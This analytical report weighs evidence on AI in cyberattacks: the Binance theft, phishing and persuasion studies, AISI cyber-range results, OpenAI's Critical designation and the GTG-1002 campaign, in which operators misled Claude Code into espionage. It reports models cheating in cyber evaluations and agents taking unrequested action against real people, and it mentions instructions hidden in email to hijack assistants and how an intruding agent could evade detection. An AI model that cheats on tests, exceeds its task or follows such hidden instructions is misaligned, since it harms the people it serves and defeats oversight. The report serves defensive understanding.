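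Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets (The Block, 2026), leaving roughly $3.5 billion out of reach. It promised to cover customers' losses itself, and by early December its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said it had done so in full (Financial Watch, *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack*, 2026).

### The attribution to North Korea

On 31 October, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea and linked it to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean group that it also blames for taking $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) notes that two companies that trace cryptocurrency, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, had named the same group within a day of the theft. The FBI's alert listed 628 cryptocurrency addresses that it linked to the thieves, but it named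 no individuals and did not explain how the thieves got into Binance.

North Korea denies the theft. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of the country's leader, called the accusation a "grave political provocation", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026). She pointed out that the American government had said it would confiscate stolen cryptocurrency and keep it as a strategic reserve, and suggested that this might be a clue to who was behind the theft. South Korean officials thought her response unusual because North Korea's foreign ministry normally issues such denials.

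Kim's argument concerns who might gain and doesn't explain the movement of the money that the FBI and the tracing companies followed. The false job interview also fits earlier thefts that investigators have blamed on North Korea, although other criminals can copy the method. The attribution is probably right, but the published evidence is mostly the addresses and the resemblance to those earlier thefts.

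### The part that AI played

Binance's report lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but it does not show that an AI ran the attack. Mynavi News notes that it also does not explain which function of the tool the attackers abused. They might have used it to learn more about the two engineers, or to run something on the engineers' machines. The second seems more likely because, according to the report, the tool helped them gain control of the computers, though they may have done both. The National reports that Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and the controls on who can use them, which would be a sensible response in either case.

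Segal thinks the new element in the theft was the use of the company's own AI tool. The tampered installer, the false recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions did not require a language model, and much of this resembles what North Korean groups did before AI agents existed.

They may well have had some help from AI. SBS News' *핵미사일보다 치명적인 한 방…AI 달고 8조 원 털어간 북한 해커들* (2026) describes Microsoft's analysis of eight North Korean groups, including the one the FBI calls TraderTraitor. Microsoft puts that group among the three that have gone furthest in building AI into their work. They use it to write deceptive documents and malware, to gain further access on infected computers, and to create false profiles on professional networking sites. People still choose the targets and make the final decisions. This is evidence of how the group usually works, but it does not establish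 that AI helped create the recruiter who contacted the Binance engineer.

Binance's account may also change. On 30 October the company suspected one engineer's laptop, and within days it had found further points of entry. It describes its findings as subject to independent review, and in early December it had not said when the outside audits would finish. It also has an interest in making the attack sound hard to stop. When it called the malware "0-day", the vulnerability analyst Will Dormann objected that there is no such thing. A zero-day is a flaw in software, and he argued that two Binance employees had run malicious programs that the company's security products failed to notice. Binance co-founder Changpeng Zhao said that some of the details were embarrassing.

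Zhao also thought that public explanations had simplified the attack. He said it lasted many months, perhaps years, and targeted hundreds of employees and systems, only a few of which were compromised. Binance says it blocked 57 attacks in 2026 that it suspects were linked to North Korea, many of which used similar false interviews and tampered tools. These accounts suggest the attackers knew the staff less precisely than the sequence from June to October implies, because they tried many people and the public has heard about the ones who let them in. The June infection still gave them a way to tell which machines were worth reaching once they were inside, which a large number of attempts alone would not have done.

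### A company's own AI assistant

Many companies give employees an AI assistant that can search email, shared files, calendars and job tickets, and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. The assistant needs access to much of the company's written information to be useful, and that access also makes it useful to an intruder.

In the warehouse case, the attacking AI needed three weeks to read the service company's records. If the company had connected an AI assistant to them, the intruder could have asked it who approved maintenance visits, because the company would already have gathered the records and made them searchable. Copying thousands of emails may set off an alarm, but these questions might not look strange, since new employees ask who approves what all the time.

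How much an intruder gains depends partly on whose permissions the assistant uses. Some assistants can open only what the employee using them can open. An intruder with a junior clerk's account is then limited to what the clerk can open, but this may be more than anyone intended, because employees often have access to folders they have never looked at, and the assistant will search those too. Other assistants have their own accounts with broader access so that they can serve many people. If such an assistant is poorly restricted, an intruder who controls one unimportant account may be able to learn things that the account's owner could not.

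AI assistants that can act for employees are a further risk. A company may let one send messages, change records or run programs. An intruder who gains control of it can do the same with its permissions, and colleagues may trust a message from an internal tool more than one from outside. An outsider could also gain this control without an employee's account by hiding instructions in an email or document that the assistant reads.

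In May, about five months before the Binance theft, Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that attackers with access to an organisation's AI systems could use them to collect sensitive information on a large scale or to explore the network. The warning followed a case in March in which a criminal group called TeamPCP said it had tampered with several widely used software packages, including LiteLLM, which companies use to connect their own programs to AI models from different suppliers. Through such packages the group stole passwords and access keys, and it made money from them with the help of ransom and extortion gangs. The stolen keys could have included those for AI services that pass through LiteLLM. The documented harm in that case was the theft of credentials and the extortion that followed, and the researchers raised the use of a victim's own AI for reconnaissance only as a possibility.

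An assistant's answers depend on the records it can read. At the company with the 200 payments, an assistant that had read only the manual would reply that every payment needs two approvals, which was true of only 180. To learn about the other 20, an intruder would need an assistant that could also see the payment log or the supervisor's email of 29 June.

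## How well can AI deceive employees?

An intruder who has read the supervisor's email of 29 June knows when the staff will skip the second approval, but still has to get the clerk to send a false payment. Whether the clerk sends it depends on the message he receives and how closely he looks at it.

AI can improve such a message in three ways. It can write better, without the odd grammar that gives many frauds away. It can add personal facts, such as the clerk's name, job and current project. It can also use the staff's routine, by sending the request on 30 June in the supervisor's name and giving the closing of the accounts as the excuse. An attacker needs only a language model and a search engine for the first two, but learning the routine usually takes records from inside the company.

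### The experiment of 2024

An often-quoted click rate of 54% for phishing emails written by AI comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people through campus flyers and university email groups, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The participants gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the researchers had recorded who clicked the link.

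An AI agent searched the web for each person in two of the four groups. It usually read two to five sources, such as a personal website or workplace page, and compiled a profile of the person's interests, work and colleagues. Of these profiles, 88% were accurate and useful, and 4% were inaccurate. A language model then wrote each person an email from their profile. In one group the AI worked alone, and 54% of recipients clicked the link in the email. In the other, a person could step in to improve the AI's work, and 56% clicked. In the remaining two groups, 54% clicked the link in an email written by human experts, and 12% clicked the link in a generic email.

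With about 25 people in each group, one person's click moves the rate by four points, so the true rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters. The human experts and the AI also had different tasks. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering a research project broad enough to suit almost any student or academic. The AI wrote to each person individually and knew much more about them, but did no better. The generic email differed from the others in its offer and style as well as in its lack of personal detail, so the gap between 12% and 54% doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

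*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the work, published in June 2026. The number of participants and the click rates are unchanged, so the later date does not reflect new evidence. The 54% figure still comes from a small test of 2024 models on people who had agreed to receive emails from strangers.

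### Better language

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues came closer to testing language alone in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024). They worked with the security team of a large American university, which regularly sends its staff imitation phishing emails as training. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. The researchers then adjusted the professional's drafts to match the AI's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency, but did not change their style. Each of the six emails went to about 1,500 of the university's 9,129 employees.

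One email appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor and asked for information about professional development. Another, from a university events address, offered glasses for a coming solar eclipse. The last was a job offer from an employee the recipient did not know.

| Email | Clicked: AI | Clicked: professional | Entered data: AI | Entered data: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.3% | 21.7% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
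| Eclipse glasses | 10.3% | 6.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Job offer | 4.8% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The supervisor's request did equally well whether or not the AI wrote it. The AI had a clear advantage only with the eclipse glasses, and that result compares only two emails, so a lucky phrase may partly explain it. The story mattered far more than the writer. Employees were more than four times as likely to click on the supervisor's request as on the job offer. But these stories differed in both sender and subject, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to the supervisor's name.

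A communications professional is a high standard to compare a language model against. A fraudster who writes poor English has more to gain from using a model, but Bethany and colleagues did not measure that gain.

### Personal facts

The largest test of phishing emails that use personal facts, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), involved 7,741 employees at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The researchers started with only email addresses. Their software searched the web for each address and found public information about 4,010 people. Small language models on the researchers' own hardware then turned the results into a profile of each person, picked a suitable sender from a prepared list, and wrote an email that might invite the person to a conference or propose a collaboration.

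Of the people who received one of these personalised emails, 10.4% clicked. (Czybik and colleagues give 10.0%, because they divide by the number sent.) The click rate was 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a person. This again suggests that it hardly matters whether AI or a person writes a generic email, although the two emails used different cover stories. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate.

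That probably overstates the effect of the personal facts. Most of the people who got generic emails were employees the web search had found nothing about, and they may differ in other ways, such as how often they use their accounts. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 employees who did have public information. Click rates in those small groups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, averaging about 6%. The rate for personalised emails was somewhat less than double that average. The emails' topics also differed, since one generic email was about a password and the other about a survey.

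A senior researcher with experience of phishing also wrote to 99 employees by hand, using the same kind of public information and the same list of senders. The researcher spent five minutes on research and two on writing for each person, and 24.2% clicked. The models had similar facts but used them less well. Their click rate was about 12% for people with short or medium profiles and about 6% for people with long profiles, which gave the models more information. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more and strayed further from the person's actual work when the profile was long. People with a large public presence may also be more careful with email.

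The AI makes up for its lower click rate with volume. Each email took it about 45 seconds and cost about three cents, and the emails got 330 clicks. At the 24.2% click rate of handwritten emails, the researcher would have had to write about 1,360 to get as many clicks, which would have taken 160 hours. Better models would presumably narrow the gap in quality. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles than their small models. They had warned the employees a week beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming, which an attacker would not do.

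In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) added details about the recipient in smaller steps, but in a survey. They asked 180 working Americans about their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails to each of them. Two emails mentioned only the workplace, two added the person's name and job title, two also added their responsibilities, and the last two added a coworker and a shared project. The participants knew all the emails were fake and said what they would do with each one.

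When the email mentioned only their workplace, participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. This rose to 36.4% when the email added their name and title, stayed at 36.3% when it also added their responsibilities, and reached 43.0% when it also added a coworker and project. These percentages are based on what people said in a survey about phishing, so they can be compared with each other but not with the click rates from Braunschweig. Adding responsibilities to the job title made no measurable difference. Adding the coworker and project, which are harder for an outsider to find out, may have made more difference, but the clear difference was between the most and least detailed emails.

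Personal detail also affected what people would do if they did not click. While 37% would have reported the emails with the least detail, only 28% would have reported those with the most. More would have deleted the most detailed emails instead, which would protect them but leave their colleagues without a warning.

### Knowledge of routine

Survey participants often explained their ratings by comparing an email with their ordinary working day. A message about scheduling fooled one person because scheduling was such a large part of their job. Another rejected an email that mentioned lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". Others noticed that the request had come through the wrong channel. One would have looked for the document in Microsoft Teams, and another would have expected a phone call. In 58 of the 62 comments about the means of communication, participants gave it as a reason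 for doubt.

An attacker who had read the company's messages would know whether its staff share documents by email or in Teams, but GPT-4o wrote its emails without this information. However, these comments are people's explanations of their own judgments. Francia and colleagues did not give the model correct information about staff routines for some emails and withhold it for others, so they could not measure how much difference the information made.

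Something similar happened by accident in the university test. Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the 463 employees who had entered data, and 34 replied. Some of them had talked to their supervisor about professional development earlier the same day, and then received an email on that subject that appeared to come from the supervisor. An attacker who could read the supervisor's calendar could have timed the email deliberately.

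An older experiment, summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), hints at the same thing. Researchers sent several kinds of phishing email to 7,225 undergraduates. A threat to their course registration drew clicks from 37.3%, compared with 13.3% on average. Every student has to register, so the message fitted their situation, but it also threatened them with a loss, and the experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

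Researchers have come close to isolating the effect of language, and found little effect when the human writer is good. They have partly isolated the effect of personal facts, which is real but perhaps smaller than the headline figure. The effect of knowing an approval routine appears to be untested. A proper test would send employees two versions of a request with the same names and equally good writing. Only one version would appear to come from the right approver, arrive on the right day and take the usual form. Such a test would be hard to run because researchers would need a company's private records and would have to deceive its staff during real work. Francia and colleagues chose a survey partly to avoid sending such personal deceptions to real workplaces.

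The Carbanak thefts are some evidence that this knowledge is valuable. But the thieves used it mainly to put false payments where nobody would check them, which is different from persuading a clerk to approve one.

### Persuasion in live conversation

An attacker who holds a conversation with an employee, rather than sending a single email, has to answer the employee's doubts, and research on persuasion suggests that AI would be good at this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked about it for around 14 minutes, and rated it again.

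The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the subjects and had been paid to research them. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost to the AI when they tried again.

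The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. In the first experiment it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached group. An AI that poses as an employee's supervisor would lose this advantage, because it would have to keep its replies as short and slow as the supervisor's. It could still argue about as well as the debaters, with any number of employees at once.

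There are larger differences between these participants and a wary employee. The participants had agreed to a conversation and lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. An employee can ignore the message, call the supervisor or ask a colleague, and may get into trouble for giving way. The tasks differ too. The AI in the experiment argued openly and at length for a policy, and a shift of a few points counted as success. A fraudster has to make an employee believe a false identity and then take a particular action, so making the employee slightly more sympathetic to the request is not enough.

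In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children. This shows that it can get people to act as well as agree. But Save the Children is a legitimate charity, so a request to donate to it is not suspicious. Nobody in these experiments faced an AI that pretended to be a colleague and had an answer for each doubt.

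### Cloned voices and false video

These experiments all used text, but a phone or video call can be more convincing because people trust a voice or a face they know. The best-known fraud of this kind took place in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. He then made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million ($25 million).

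Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake. Arup later confirmed that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. A police officer said he believed they had downloaded genuine videos beforehand and used AI to add the voices. If so, the fake colleagues could say only what the fraudsters had prepared, so the case is not evidence that an AI could have answered the employee's questions.

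The case does show a wary employee being deceived. He had recognised the message as fraudulent, but the call overcame his suspicion because it seemed to be independent confirmation, although the fraudsters had arranged both. The secrecy of the supposed deal also gave him a reason not to ask anyone else.

A more recent deception lasts much longer than a call. Jackson and colleagues, citing the AI developer Anthropic, report that North Korean operatives with minimal coding ability use AI to keep engineering jobs at Fortune 500 companies. Their coworkers believe they are working with a competent programmer. The use of AI is reasonably well established in this case, because a company that runs a model can see what people ask it to do.

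Many other claims about AI fraud have weaker evidence. The interviewers who deceived a Binance engineer by live video in September 2026 may have used false faces, but people can also pose as recruiters without them. Good writing is also weak evidence that AI wrote an email, since the communications professional's emails were about as effective as GPT-4's. At the American university, phishing incidents rose by about 15% between 2022 and 2023, and Bethany and colleagues suggest that language models may be the cause. They may be right, but a rise in the number of messages does not show who or what wrote them. Records from the model's provider, a recording of the call or the fraudster's own files would be much better evidence.

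### The chance of deceiving one employee in 200

An attacker who only wants a way into the network does not need a high success rate. Suppose a company has 200 employees, and each has a 2% chance of being deceived by a message. If their responses are independent, the chance that all 200 resist it is 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 1.8%. The chance that at least one of them is deceived is therefore

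1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%.

The attacker would deceive four people on average. The 2% rate is reasonable, since about 5% of all recipients in the American university test entered data, though only about 1% did so for the job offer.

Real employees' responses are correlated, because they have had the same training, they talk to each other, and the same mistake in a message may alert all of them. Suppose that half of an attacker's stories fit the company, and each employee has a 4% chance of believing them, while the other half contain an error so obvious that nobody believes them. The average chance for each employee is still 2%. But the chance that a given story deceives at least one person is now only about 50%, because half of the stories deceive nobody.

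Reporting has a similar effect. If someone reports the message after 20 people have read it, and the company deletes it from the other 180 inboxes, the chance that it has already deceived someone is about 33%. This is one reason the fall in reporting in the American survey is worrying. But attackers can learn from a failure and try again with a better story, which raises the chance again.

The calculation counts deceiving any employee as a success, but the attacker often needs to deceive a specific one. In the warehouse case, a single manager approved the maintenance visits. If she has a 2% chance of being deceived by a message, sending it to 199 other people does not change that chance, but it may give the attacker a colleague's account from which to write to her. Bethany and colleagues asked employees who had entered their data whether an internal address had influenced their decision to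 trust the email, and the average answer was 4.77 out of 5.

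## How much of an intrusion can an AI carry out alone?

Deceiving an employee usually gives an intruder access to one account or one computer, and most of the intrusion is still to be done. The Carbanak thieves did much of the rest by hand. To do it alone, an AI needs technical skills, such as finding and using software flaws, and must be able to follow a long plan and recover when part of it fails.

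Much of the public evidence on both comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It started by asking models questions in a chat, then gave them puzzles, and now also simulates attacks on whole networks.

### Puzzles and known flaws

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, an AI agent has to find and use a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could solve expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, solved them 73% of the time.

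A capture-the-flag puzzle is easier than an intrusion in two ways. The solver knows there is a weakness to find, whereas an intruder may spend days on a machine that has none. The puzzle also ends once the solver finds the flag, while an intruder who gets into one machine still has to decide where to go next. The easier puzzles no longer distinguish between the best models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that every leading model had fully solved AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026.

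In another kind of test, the agent is given a publicly known flaw and has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. The criminal system that Google found in 2026 did something similar with security updates. One such test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The agent receives the software from before and after each fix, and earns some credit for partial progress.

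GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may overstate the model's ability, because its training data probably included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On this set, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it found during the tests.

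In these tests, though, someone else has usually found the flaw already, and there is no network beyond the one program.

### A simulated attack on a company

A cyber range tests an AI agent on every stage of an intrusion. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, and the agent's goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent must explore the network, steal passwords, break into machines and move between them. The attack has 32 steps, divided into nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026), and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

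The agent starts on the network without passwords, so the range skips the stage at which an attacker might have deceived somebody to get in. It contains machines, services and flaws but no employees, so the agent has nobody to deceive later either.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

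Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. However, the newer version also completed AISI's other range, an industrial one that the earlier version had failed to complete, which makes a real improvement more likely.

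The attempts used a lot of computing, which testers measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and no model that it tested solved the range with fewer than 30 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, so AISI expects that a larger budget would have produced better results. Giving older models more tokens mostly raised the cost, because many of them stopped making progress early, which AISI attributes to losing track of what they had done and recovering poorly from failures.

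By late October 2026 AISI had not announced results on The Last Ones for newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The closest substitute is a set of ten long attack tasks from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before its release. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, with an average of 27%. Irregular's tasks differ from AISI's, so the 59% does not show that Astra is about as good as the newer Mythos Preview.

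Completing a task does not always prove the skill that the test was designed to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and in a later exercise some agents took unrequested action against real people and organisations. Some tests try to catch cheating. ExploitGym, another test that OpenAI used, counts an exploit only if a separate AI judge confirms that the agent used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

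### The arithmetic of 32 steps

An agent needs a very high success rate at each step to finish a long chain. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that the agent has one try at each, and that success at one step does not affect the next. If its chance of completing a step is *p*, its chance of completing all of them is *p*^32. To finish 30% of the time, it needs

*p* = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%.

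If an intrusion takes about 32 steps and failing any one of them ends the attempt, an agent needs to succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time to finish 60% of its attempts. With a 90% success rate per step, it would finish only about 3%.

A small improvement in each step can therefore double the overall success rate. For example, the overall rate rises from 30% to 60% when the failure rate per step falls from 3.7% to 1.6%. Testers who looked only at single steps would need several hundred tries with each version of a model to be reasonably sure of that difference, but in a range it may decide whether the attack succeeds. This is one reason a model's results on puzzles can improve gradually while its results on a range seem to jump.

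The 32 steps of The Last Ones are probably not equally hard. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts in April completed every step, and the average over all ten was 22 steps, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. If the steps were equally hard, the failed attempts of an agent with a 30% success rate would end after about 12 steps on average. The model apparently got through the early steps fairly reliably and then reached a few much harder ones. If so, learning to do one or two of those hard steps could raise the success rate more than getting slightly better at every step.

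A real agent can also try again when a step fails. The table shows what happens if an agent has an 80% chance of completing a step on each try.

| Tries allowed at each step | Chance of completing a step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 96% | 27% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 77% |

With one try per step, the agent would finish fewer than one attack in a thousand, but with three it would finish most of them. If it fails a step because it lacks a skill, the third try will fail too. To benefit from retrying, the agent has to notice that it failed, remember what it tried and do something different. Older models lacked these abilities, and better recovery is presumably one reason that newer models gain more from a large token budget.

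An attacker can also repeat the whole attack. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 97% of the time. Ten attempts on one company might alert it, but a criminal who attacked ten similar companies once each could expect to succeed against about three of them.

### Defenders and alarms

On The Last Ones, retrying uses tokens but has no other downside for the agent. AISI explains that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. On a company's network, a failed login or a crashed program may lead someone to investigate.

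An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tries, and can retry each step without limit, will fail about eight times over 32 steps. If each failure has a 5% chance of alerting someone, the agent will finish unnoticed about two thirds of the time. If the chance is 20%, that falls to about a fifth. Even fairly poor monitoring could therefore stop many attacks that would succeed on the cyber range, as long as someone responds to the alarm in time.

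AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. It is building test ranges with active monitoring and people or software that respond to an attack, which should provide much better evidence.

Irregular's results also suggest caution, because Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at breaking in but hardly better at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports average success rates on short tests of individual skills. Astra scored 100% in both finding and exploiting flaws and simulated network attacks, but only 52% in avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

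A little evidence comes from a defended system. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of AISI's research platform. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But people organised the search, and they did not have to avoid detection.

### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

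AISI tracks progress with a measure called a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The tasks are narrow, mostly self-contained puzzles, and AISI measures their length by estimating how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes of expert time.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In a year, a time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster rate.

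Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether this is an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it has good reason to be cautious. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI could no longer use the tasks to find where it would start to fail. AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

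The trend up to February is better supported. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software work in general.

The time horizon probably understates what the models can do, because AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on its cyber ranges. AISI keeps the limit to compare old and new models. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. But a time horizon of several hours on separate puzzles does not mean that a model can carry out an intrusion of the same length, because an intrusion has many more steps that can fail and someone may be trying to stop it.

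### OpenAI's "Critical" level

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities set two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High, the lower one, if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice.

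A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for an attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A hardened system is one whose makers or owners have added protections and closed off easy ways in. OpenAI's main evidence came from laboratory tests in which Astra attacked a widely used browser and an operating system. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to give Astra ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra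 also took control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

These results support the first condition, though readers could reasonably disagree about whether a browser and an operating system, along with the other tests, amount to "many" critical systems. They are weaker evidence for the second, because neither target was a company network with people defending it.

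Irregular's findings were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The tests used different conditions, which may explain why this seems to contradict OpenAI's result. For example, Astra had web access in OpenAI's tests but not in Irregular's. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently.

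The designation is OpenAI's own judgement, based on its own definition. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The designation committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards and more limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, so it was not simply good publicity, although a developer may benefit from a reputation for powerful models.

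Neither condition mentions deceiving people. The 2025 framework puts that ability in a separate research category, for models that can carry out a long series of actions without direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Astra's Critical designation is therefore no evidence that it could get the warehouse manager to approve a false maintenance visit.

### Models that run without a provider

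People can use closed models such as Mythos Preview and Astra only through systems that the developer controls and can monitor, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 case. An open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public, so anyone can download them and run the model on private machines, where no provider sees what it is doing. Users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

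AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that in mid-2026 the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The lower end of the estimate comes from narrow tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI considers the result from its ranges weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. AISI also cannot tell from the scores whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because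 it could not sustain a long plan.

In July the British institute and its American counterpart tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than GLM-5.2 and became the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, but remained well behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

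If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind, one as capable as the April version of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI had not announced one by late October. It had warned that its estimate of the gap did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K3's results suggest that they may take longer to do so.

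For now, an attacker who wants to avoid a provider's attention has to use a weaker model, but can run it more cheaply. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on one of its ranges costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6.

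## How have states and criminals used AI agents in real attacks?

On AISI's cyber ranges, an AI agent works alone because the testers want to see how far it can get. Real attackers step in wherever that helps, so how much an agent does alone in a real attack depends on what its operators are willing to leave to it as well as on what it can do.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Anthropic's software to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful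 of them.

The group used Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets the company's Claude models write programs and run commands. Around it the group built its own software, which split each attack into small tasks, passed them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. The operators also misled the model about their purpose. The campaign had six phases:

1. An operator entered a target. The software then set Claude to work on several targets in parallel.
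2. Claude explored the targets' systems with almost no guidance. At one victim it mapped the whole internal network and picked out valuable systems such as databases.
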